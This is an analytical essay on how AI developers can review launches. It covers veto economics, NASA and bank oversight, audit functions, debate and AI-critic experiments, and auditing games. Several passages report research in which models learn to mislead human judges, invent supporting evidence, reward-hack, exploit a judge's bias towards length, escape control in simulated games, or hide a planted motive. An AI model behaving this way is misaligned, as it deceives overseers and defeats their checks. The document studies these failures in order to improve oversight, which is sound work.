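A launch review is simpler than a choice among projects, because the reviewer can only approve or block. Suppose that 90% of a company's launches are safe, that a safe launch is worth $1 million and that an unsafe one costs $5 million. The reviewer has a veto and wants what is best for the company. If she knows nothing more about any launch, approving one is worth 0.9 × $1 million − 0.1 × $5 million, or $400,000 on average, and blocking it is worth nothing. She therefore approves every launch, and her veto has no effect.

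If a reviewer learns the truth about 20% of launches, she blocks the unsafe ones among them and approves everything else. On average she stops one unsafe launch in five.

| Reviewer | Safe launches | Unsafe launches | Total value of 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a veto, knows nothing | 90 | 10 | 40 |
| Has a veto, learns the truth 20% of the time | 90 | 8 | 50 |
| Has a veto, learns the truth 50% of the time | 90 | 5 | 65 |
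| Has a veto, always knows the truth | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Always knows the truth, but the builders ignore her | 90 | 10 | 40 |

The example only partly supports the view. A reviewer who knows everything achieves nothing if the builders ignore her, but a veto is also useless to a reviewer who has no information. If she learns the truth with probability k and her objections succeed with probability a, she stops a share k × a of the unsafe launches. With k at 20% and a at 90%, she stops 18%, and a perfect veto would raise that only to 20%. With k at 80% and a at 10%, she stops 8%, and a perfect veto would raise that to 80%. A company should therefore find out which its reviewers lack before deciding what to give them.

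The result also depends on how harmful an unsafe launch is. If the harm were more than 9 times the value of a launch, instead of 5 times, an uninformed reviewer would block every launch unless the builders brought her evidence. The catastrophes that AI laboratories worry about would do far more harm than that, but the chance of one is presumably also far below 10%.

A reviewer can use some kinds of authority after a launch. Aghion and Tirole describe a boss who lets a project start without her approval and can stop it later at a cost. She stops it only if the loss she expects from letting it continue is larger than that cost. This arrangement could suit a chatbot, which a company can switch off, but not a model that anyone can download, because the company can't get the copies back.

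### Can a veto bring information?

Supporters of the view reply that authority changes how much a reviewer knows. In the example, learning the truth about 50% of launches instead of 20% is worth an extra 15 per 100 proposals if the builders must obey the reviewer, and nothing if they can ignore her, so without authority she might sensibly spend her time on something else. Aghion and Tirole find the same effect in their model, where a boss who gives away the right to decide makes less effort to inform herself.

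Reviewers can also use a veto to get information from developers. Aghion and Tirole point out that even an uninformed boss can sometimes withhold approval until the subordinate shows that his proposal isn't harmful. This requires what they call hard information, which the boss can verify immediately and without effort. A log of which tests ran comes close to this, but a reviewer may need another engineer to recognize that a test was poor. The method therefore works best for facts that take the least expertise to verify.

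The builders in the example also know that the reviewer would rather approve a launch she knows nothing about than block it, so they may say nothing and wait for her to give in. A company can prevent this with a rule that puts the burden of proof on the builders and that she can't waive.

Developers may also tell a reviewer less if the reviewer has authority over them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who shares what he knows helps his boss investigate, which makes her more likely to overrule him. He shares only if he expects more from her choice than from the chance of getting his own way. If he has an 80% chance of finding the project he wants, he keeps quiet when her favourite would give him only 30% of the benefit, but talks when it would give him 90%. Similarly, a developer might mention an odd test result to a friendly adviser but not to someone who could delay his launch.

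Frequent vetoes may make builders work less hard. Aghion and Tirole distinguish their model from ordinary monitoring, such as checking for tax cheating, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong and more checking improves behaviour. In their model, a subordinate has to find a good project, and he puts less effort into looking if he expects the boss to overrule him. By that logic, a reviewer should be strict about skipped tests but more careful about overruling a team that is trying to invent a new safeguard. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a boss can build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. That suggestion is perhaps the best defence of OpenAI's instruction to its advisory group to disrupt launches as little as possible.

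### NASA's safety staff

NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, with everyone on board. Both times it had safety staff who were supposed to challenge its engineers and managers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who wrote a book about the first accident, later worked for the board that investigated the second. In a chapter of NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she blamed both accidents partly on "structural secrecy". She meant that the way NASA organised its work hid the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for technical oversight, which can happen without anyone lying.

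NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority, and they couldn't run their own tests to challenge the engineers' conclusions. They heard about a problem only if the engineers already considered it serious. NASA had also cut their numbers and moved more of the work to contractors. A safety panel from outside the agency was more independent, but it inspected infrequently.

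Hot gas had been damaging the O-rings, the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, since the second shuttle flight. The design didn't allow for this, but the shuttles kept coming back, and engineers and managers gradually began to treat the damage as normal. Before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F because cold could affect the seals. Their own managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later. According to Vaughan's chapter for NASA (2006), 34 people in three places had joined the teleconference about the cold, but nobody had told a safety representative that it was happening.

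A safety officer with a veto on that call might have saved the crew. The engineers had already supplied the knowledge, so she would only have had to back them. A veto would have helped much less in the years before, because nearly everyone at NASA, including the safety staff, believed the seal damage was acceptable, and an officer who couldn't run her own tests had little reason to disagree.

The presidential commission on the accident recommended a new safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout NASA. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. Each space centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director and got its money from the activities it oversaw.

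In 2003 a large piece of insulating foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's left wing during launch. Analysts noticed it on film the next day, and engineers wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for pictures during the 16-day mission, and none succeeded. Senior managers had come to believe that foam couldn't seriously damage the shuttle. They wouldn't ask for pictures until the engineers proved that the flight was unsafe, which the engineers couldn't do without the pictures.

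Safety representatives attended the meetings of the engineers analysing the damage and of the managers running the mission, but the board found them "present but passive". When a contractor questioned one of them about the damage analysis, the representative said it was adequate, and the contractor asked nothing more. The highest-ranking safety representative at headquarters left the decision about pictures to the shuttle programme's managers.

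All these people had plenty of formal power. NASA told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, a chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, concluded that this did not reflect reality. Some engineers had kept quiet because they feared ridicule from colleagues and managers. A veto would not have made the safety staff use the analytical tools they had. The same chapter criticised them for often accepting critical risks without any analysis to support the decision, even when they had the tools for a better assessment.

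### Banks with more powerful risk officers

The NASA accidents show how weak safety staff can fail, but two accidents can't show whether stronger staff usually do better. Banks provide more cases. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 large US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they combined six facts about each company into an index of how strong and independent its risk management was.

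Four of the facts concern the chief risk officer: whether the company has one, whether the officer is an executive, whether the officer is among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. For the others, Ellul and Yerramilli checked whether the board committee that oversees risk met more often than average and whether any of its independent directors had worked in banking or finance.

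They then compared the index with each company's tail risk in the following year, measured as the average loss on its shares over the worst 5% of trading days. This loss averaged 4.7% across the sample. When the index was one standard deviation higher, tail risk was about 5.4% lower, which is a loss of about 4.4% instead of 4.7%. When they compared each company only with itself in other years, tail risk was 13.2% lower, which is a loss of about 4.1%. Companies with a high index before the 2008 financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

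These results fit the view fairly well, because most of the index measures the risk officer's rank and pay. But the index also includes the directors' experience, so it doesn't separate authority from knowledge. It also isn't clear that stronger risk management caused the lower risk, because a bank that becomes more cautious may promote its risk officer and sell its riskiest assets in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that this couldn't be the whole explanation, though they accept that the two explanations are very hard to tell apart.

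The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a better test by requiring publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already complied, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. Risk fell after the law passed, but the paper found no evidence that the new committees or officers had reduced it. One comparison gave weak evidence that appointing a chief risk officer increased risk.

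Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggested two reasons why the law might have no effect. Banks might treat the requirement as a nuisance and give the new officers no real power, or the officers and committee members might not be qualified enough to catch serious problems. The first would support the view that authority matters more and the second would count against it, but the study doesn't show which applied. It does suggest that a job title achieves little by itself. Ellul and Yerramilli, who define the job more broadly, found that companies had a chief risk officer 80.6% of the time, but that the officer was among the five best-paid executives only 20.5% of the time.

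### Auditors who report to the board

An AI laboratory could strengthen its reviewers without giving them a veto by having some of them report to the board. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) proposes doing this through internal audit, the third of the three lines. The auditors could tell the directors which safety practices don't work and how much risk the company is taking, and employees could report wrongdoing to the auditors. Normally the head of audit proposes a plan of work and the board approves it, so a manager can't keep an awkward subject out of the plan as easily as NASA's managers could ignore a request for pictures.

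*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three things these auditors could examine. They could test the model itself, but this takes scarce specialists and the results soon go out of date. They could check the systems around the model, such as access controls and monitoring, with skills that ordinary IT auditors have. Or they could check decisions, such as whether a safety committee approved a launch before it went ahead. Checking decisions is the cheapest option and requires the least technical knowledge, so it suits auditors with more authority than expertise.

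An auditor who reads only a company's policies can miss the danger. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a US credit bureau that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had lists of its risks and written policies for handling incidents, but it had not fixed known weaknesses in its software.

The company must also decide whether to employ the auditors itself. Auditors who work near the builders learn how a safety process operates in practice and can see whether promised repairs happen. They may also like the people they are auditing, or have helped design the controls they are now supposed to judge. Outsiders know less about the company, and it has to trust them with its secrets. Gomez and colleagues compare three arrangements:

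| Auditors | Closeness to builders | Independence | Protection of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | High; they know the systems and can follow repairs over time | Good if they report to the board, but outsiders may doubt it | Information stays inside the company |
| Employees with outside specialists | Employees know the company; specialists add missing skills | Easier for outsiders to believe | Employees can keep the most sensitive material to themselves |
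| Outside firm | Low; it may not see how safety work happens in practice | Looks strong, but weaker if the firm also sells the company other services | The company must share secrets or limit the audit |

Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent head of audit inside the company who can bring in specialists. This seems sensible, but the specialists may see very little. Gomez and colleagues cite a review of Anthropic's sabotage report by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. METR relied mainly on the company's answers about a detailed list of assumptions instead of inspecting the sensitive evidence itself. A company can change its arrangement as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, began with outside auditors, then mixed them with employees, and by 2024 did most of the audit work itself. An AI laboratory that recruits auditors from its own safety team would need to make them wait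 before auditing controls they helped build.

Auditors work more slowly than AI developers. Companies usually audit even their riskiest activities only once a year, while Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major AI model came out about every 110 days. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, roughly half that interval, and gives only limited assurance. Schuett accepts that internal audit creates friction and that senior managers can capture it. He also accepts that its benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognise a practice that doesn't work, so reporting directly to the board can't replace expertise.

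### Legal backing

The law can give reviewers some of the authority that their employers don't give them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many leading developers have signed, requires each company to make someone responsible for assessing how well it manages systemic risks, meaning risks of very large-scale harm. Gomez and colleagues explain that the results must go to the board or an equivalent body, but that the company can choose who does the work and how to organise it. An employee with this responsibility could insist that the directors see a critical assessment against managers' wishes, but the rule doesn't by itself let her stop a launch.

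An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers of frontier AI to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An annual audit will usually come too late to affect a particular launch. It might still help internal reviewers, because a manager who dismisses a written objection will have to consider that an outsider may read it later.

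California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires protections for whistleblowers. Aghion and Tirole offer an argument for such rules when they say that contracts or the law should protect employees from having to carry out orders they find offensive, such as covering up a scandal. These protections help a reviewer who has already found something and fears for her job. They help much less if she can't get the training records, because she may have nothing to report.

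## Can a judge who knows less reach the right verdict?

If a reviewer who knows less than the builders can still tell a sound safety argument from an unsound one, a company can manage with a few experts and a good procedure. Otherwise, requiring the builders to convince her achieves little, and an AI adviser may only make her more confident in a wrong answer. Since 2022, researchers have tested this ability by giving people or weaker AI models questions that are too hard for them, adding help from a better-informed source, and counting the right answers. Most of the questions had two possible answers, so random guessing would be right half the time.

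### Debates about a hidden text

Bowman and colleagues (2022) let people chat with a language model while answering hard exam questions, or questions about a story they didn't have time to read. People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone, which suggested that a person could usefully supervise a model that knew more. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they were right and 5.6 when they were wrong, and they did best when they sent none. They may have answered when they knew the answer and copied the model when they didn't. Doing so raises the score but doesn't help people catch mistakes they couldn't have caught alone. The story questions didn't show this pattern.

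Debate got its first good result in an experiment with human debaters. Michael and colleagues, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), asked judges questions about a story that only the debaters could read. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this work, the researchers hired half of New York University's debate team. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and defends the wrong one half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) then used AI models as the debaters. Human judges got 88% right, compared with 60% without help, and AI judges got 76% right, compared with 48%.

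Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the test to mathematics, programming and logic, where nobody hid anything from the judge. The judges were AI models weaker than the debaters. Debate still beat consultancy, but it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

The hidden text probably explains much of the difference. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a ship's captain knew of a leak. One of them can settle the matter by quoting the sentence in which the mate tells him. If they disagree about whether the fourth line of a proof follows from the third, quoting the fourth line doesn't help, because the judge has already seen it and couldn't tell whether it follows. Debate is much better at giving a judge missing facts than a missing skill. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage in the story experiments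 shrank when the judge could read the passage.

A reviewer who hasn't seen the training records is in the first position, and one who can't recognise a badly designed test is in the second. Even the first reviewer has a harder job than the judges in these experiments, where both debaters had read the story. In a launch review, often only the builders have seen the records, so the review is closer to a consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that many of the judges' errors in the 2023 consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

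### Lay judges without the skill

More recent experiments do not use a hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge debates about ten little-known scientific and technical developments in which they had no expertise. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about each development. The experimenters arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each judge chose a statement, read the arguments and chose again.

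After a debate, the judges' share of right answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After a consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. This is the best evidence so far that debate between strong models can help ordinary people on subjects they don't know, but the effect is smaller than the gain suggests, because the consultancy group started ten points higher and the two groups finished only about nine points apart. Since 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing, a company couldn't let such a judge approve a dangerous model on her own.

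A company could make better use of several judges by giving more weight to the confident ones. When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes this way, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Judges who discussed the question after reading the debate did not improve, going from 63.0% right to 62.2%, so a review committee might benefit from recording its members' votes before it meets. Only 28% of judges said they were at least 85% confident after a debate, but 75% of those judges were right. A company could call in an expert when judges are less confident than that.

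An earlier experiment had a better result with claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people already had firm opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, while AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

Recchia and colleagues ran the least encouraging test of lay judges. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was right most of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes searching the internet to check it. Half also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

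GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Participants with the guidance scored 73% and those without it 74%, so after 20 minutes of research per question they did no better than someone who accepted every answer unread. They also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after the research, even when the answers were wrong. One participant concluded that the AI must be right because they had found nothing that specifically disputed it. The Nimrod's reviewers made much the same mistake when they took silence as a good sign.

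Poor guidance may explain part of the failure. Specialists reviewed the questions GPT-4 had suggested in the cases where its answer was wrong, and judged that only 39% would have led a non-expert towards the truth. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and this experiment didn't include a debate. But the participants had plenty of time and access to most of the world's public information, and they still couldn't use it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) concludes more generally that AI help has to make errors easier to detect, because otherwise the person may just reproduce them.

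None of these experiments used specialists as judges, although a company's reviewers usually know more than a random freelancer. The limited evidence available favours expertise. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 professionals as they used AI. The experts more often broke a task into parts and reviewed the AI's work critically, while the novices more often copied it and checked it only superficially. With only 20 participants, the study describes habits more than it measures them, but its findings fit what happened to the freelancers.

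### Weaker AI judges

Human judges are slow, so laboratories would like a weaker, trusted model to judge a stronger one. This worked much less well in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, debate made it slightly more likely to keep that belief.

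Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their version, one model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge who can see the whole problem decides whether the solution is right. They scored the judges on how well they recognised right and wrong solutions, weighting the two equally, and compared the results with a consultancy without a critic.

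| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points (7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

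Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once a critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. In a June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) put the condition differently: the judge has to be above a certain level of ability.

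The result for Gemini 3 Flash is the most hopeful for a less expert reviewer. The model could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, but it still became a better judge. The puzzles ask for a pattern that fits several examples, and a critic can point to an example that the proposed pattern doesn't fit. Checking that objection takes far less ability than finding the pattern. For programs, the critic can supply an input that produces the wrong output. A debate can therefore make up for a judge's missing skill when the judge can check the objection. Many claims in a safety case don't allow this. For instance, a critic has no similar example to show a reviewer who has to decide whether a model would behave differently outside a test.

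Elasky and colleagues also found that almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and that further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This is convenient for a company, since asking an AI for one set of objections is much cheaper than staging a debate. The finding might not hold against builders who are better at answering objections than these models were.

### When the other side learns what convinces

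In most of these experiments, nobody had trained the debaters on the judge's weaknesses. In practice, developers train models partly on human approval, and a model may learn to win that approval without being right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small models. One answered questions about long passages, and the other wrote programs. They trained both with rewards that imitated human approval and then asked people to assess the output. The 35 people who judged the first model's answers could see the passage but had only three minutes. The ten engineering and computer science students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each and could run it.

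Training led people to approve more of the models' answers but hardly improved the answers. On the programs, the students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On the passages, it rose from 40.8% to 48.2% with one kind of reward and from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance, with another. Without being told to deceive anyone, the models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write programs that passed the few simple tests people tend to try.

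The models were tiny by today's standards, and the time limits were harsh. But a reviewer who has two weeks to check six months of work is also short of time, and developers who learn which reports get approved may, without any dishonesty, start writing similar ones.

Two years later, Google DeepMind tested whether a critic could prevent this. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging which solutions earned a reward. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic that attacked each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Rewarding only correct answers, which requires knowing them, gave 77.3%. Keeping accuracy near its peak matters more than the two extra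 points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The critic exploited the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting the critic to 150 words, although they admit that this sometimes left it too little room to explain a real flaw. They think developers who don't restrict the critic will probably get one that fools the judge. A company that gives its reviewers an AI critic would be wise to check whether they are swayed by the number of objections.

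The gap in ability between judge and debaters also matters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to escape the other's control. They rated general ability in Elo points, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below her opponent can expect to score about 9% of the available points. They then estimated how often supervision would succeed across a 400-point gap, allowing the overseers to bridge it in several steps, with each trusted model supervising a somewhat stronger one.

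| Task | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden opponent in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Noticing a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

For stronger systems the rates fall further. The figure for debate also overstates the judge's ability, since guessing between two answers would be right about half the time. Still, one advantage of debate in these tests was that more capable judges were more accurate, while more capable debaters were no more persuasive. All four figures come from curves fitted to games between models that are now old, so they are better evidence that success falls as the capability gap grows than of how often a particular laboratory would fail.

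### AI critics and the bugs they invent

Reviewers are more likely to use an AI critic than a formal debate, and companies have tried AI critics most in programming. Elasky and colleagues cite work by McAleese and colleagues (2024), in which a model's critiques helped people find errors in programs but also reported problems that did not exist. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise, so critics may not get much better at finding flaws in those answers as both improve.

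Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested the three current Claude 5.5 models in November. Each reviewed 90 changes that AI agents had written to Django, a widely used tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but stricter tests and a check by the researchers showed that 55 were wrong. The reviewers could read and run the code but had no access to the internet. These are the results with the models at the highest of the three effort settings:

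| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected | Average cost of a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 of 55 | 2 of 35 | $0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 55 | 3 of 35 | $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28 of 55 | 4 of 35 | Under $0.01 |

False alarms were rare here, and the main problem was that even the best reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong changes. If one change in six is wrong, as Shen and colleagues estimate for Django, 83% of changes are correct without a reviewer, and 91% of the changes Opus accepts are correct. That improvement is well worth twelve cents, but a company shouldn't take the model's approval as proof that a change is correct.

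The true result may be better, because 32 of the 55 changes counted as wrong failed tests that may demand more than the original request did. Accepting some of those may have been right. Two of the three authors work at Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI to review code, although this result does little to promote it.

Opus often remembered how Django's programmers had fixed a problem, but this didn't help it. In reviews where its memory appeared to play a part, it accepted 71% of the wrong changes, compared with 46% in other reviews. Harder problems might explain some of the difference. Opus may also have recognised a solution and stopped looking, as expert human reviewers sometimes do.

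In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the specialists who reviewed the papers for the journals, and others from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and supported by enough evidence, compared with 48.2% of those from each paper's best human reviewer.

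The comparison somewhat favours the AI reviewers because they could make at most five criticisms per paper, whereas human reviews contained almost nine on average. A reviewer limited to five will probably leave out the trivial ones. The AI reviewers also made more false criticisms than the best human reviewer. They often misunderstood the methods of a specialised field, lost track of details across long files, or treated a minor issue as a serious one. Unlike a specialist, a reviewer who doesn't know the field could not dismiss these false criticisms quickly.

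About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised something no human reviewer had mentioned, which is the best argument for using AI reviewers alongside people.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A reviewer who doesn't trust one AI critic might ask a second. Asking the same model again is nearly useless. When Shen and colleagues had Opus repeat 20 of its reviews, it reached the same verdict every time. A model from another company should give a better second opinion, as long as it makes different mistakes.

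Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. A laboratory will want its most capable models as reviewers, but their mistakes are likely to be more alike than those of weaker models.

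A little arithmetic shows what a company gains from a different model. Suppose two reviewers each accept some false claims, the first with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, and that ρ measures how strongly their mistakes go together, from 0 for unrelated mistakes upwards. The chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, both will accept the same false claim 1% of the time. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured the correlation between models' errors, ρ, for 15 open models by reading their verdicts from their internal activity. With one method, ρ averaged 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. At those correlations, both models would accept the same false claim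 4.2% of the time if they were from the same family and 3.3% if they were not. If the second model came from the same family but accepted only 5% of false claims, the rate would fall to 2.9%, so in this example a more accurate second reviewer helps more than one from a different family.

The measured effect was even smaller than in this example. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, while mixed pairs both accepted 8.9%. With another method of reading the verdicts, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. When the researchers used the models' written answers instead, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The models judged simple factual statements, so the figures could differ for a safety argument, but a reviewer shouldn't treat two approvals as twice the evidence.

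Larger panels of AI judges also provide less independent information than their size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges provided about as much as two independent ones, and the best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, estimates that 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. In that study, though, the panel beat every individual judge, and adding a new model family helped more than giving new instructions to one already on the panel. Changing the type of AI doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for making decisions and found that both made mistakes in the same places.

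Deliberation helps AI judges more when the panel includes different models. In the panels run by Carro and colleagues, the accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 slipped from 50.9% to 48.1% after deliberating. Judges in the minority gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Panels of seven judges from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%.

People appear to differ more than models do in what they notice. In the study of scientific papers, two AI reviewers raised the same point 21% of the time, while two human reviewers did so only 3% of the time. A company with two AI critics and one human reviewer will therefore probably learn more by adding a second person than a third model.

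### A trial on real decisions

All this evidence comes from questions with an answer key, and most of it from stories, puzzles and short programs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using debate or similar methods in its regular work. Better tests are hard to build. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* describes rejecting many sets of questions because the correct answers were unreliable or because there was too little room for improvement.

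Companies already have better material in their own files. A bank or a laboratory could collect old launch reviews of systems that later caused an incident and of systems that ran for years without one. Without the harmless launches, a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score. Each reviewer would see only what the original reviewer had at the time. Some would work alone, some with an AI critic and some with a debate, and another group would be people as skilled as the builders.

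The company would need about 350 verdicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 60% to 70%. Meta could easily collect that many, since it does tens of thousands of risk reviews a year. An AI laboratory with a dozen major launches a year would have too few cases, but several laboratories might pool theirs, or have many reviewers judge each one.

The AI critics must not have had access to the outcomes of the cases. Opus had memorized many of the Django fixes, and a model trained on news about a famous failure could predict it without any insight. The company should use incidents that it never made public or that happened after the model's training. It would also have to accept that some launches went well only through luck, and that it can't know how the systems it blocked would have turned out.

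Experiments with planted flaws avoid these last problems because the researchers know from the start what is wrong, but they may choose flaws that are unusually easy to find. Old cases would include failures that nobody thought to plant. They would also show how often the builders' report lacked the decisive fact, in which case no method of judging that report could have helped.

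## How much does access make up for missing knowledge?

If the developers' report leaves out the decisive fact, a reviewer has to find it elsewhere, perhaps by searching the training data, examining the model's internal activity or asking the developers. Researchers use auditing games to measure how much these kinds of access help. One team plants a flaw in a model, and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. The organisers can vary the second team's access and see whether the results change.

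### A model with a hidden motive

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known game in 2025. Their model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into recipes and asking for tips. Investigators had to find the one hidden motive that explained them all.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers gave the model this motive. They first trained it on documents about an invented research paper from Oxford, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training. Some of the preferences were harmless, like the chocolate, but one was an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act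 on 47 of them and conceal this. The model ended up doing whatever it expected to score well, whether or not that helped the user.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the motive. That is encouraging, but three successes in four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Teams also differ in skill, so when one fails, nobody can be sure whether it needed more access or better people. The organisers can't retest the same team with different access, because by then it knows the answer.

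### AI investigators

In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and read its internal activity found the model's hidden motive in 13% of attempts. It tended to fix on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel, each starting fresh, and pooled their findings, success rose to 42%. Searching the training data and reading the internals were both key to success. The researchers had used this auditing game while developing the agent, so the figures may overstate its ability.

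Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later tried the game with a different agent and without the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that the agent found the motive less than 3% of the time, even with older tools for reading the model's internals. With a new tool, it found the motive 12% to 15% of the time.

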